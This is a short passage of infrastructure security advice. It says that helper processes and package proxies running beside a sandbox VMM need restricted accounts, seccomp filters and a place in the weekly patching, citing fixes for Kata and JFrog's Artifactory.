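Like the VMM, helpers and proxies need a restricted account, a seccomp filter and a place in the weekly update. They are easy to forget because updating the host kernel or VMM doesn't update them. The fixes for Kata and JFrog's Artifactory came in new releases of those products. The team that patches the sandbox hosts may not run the package proxy, so before the next flaw becomes public, somebody has to be responsible for updating it.
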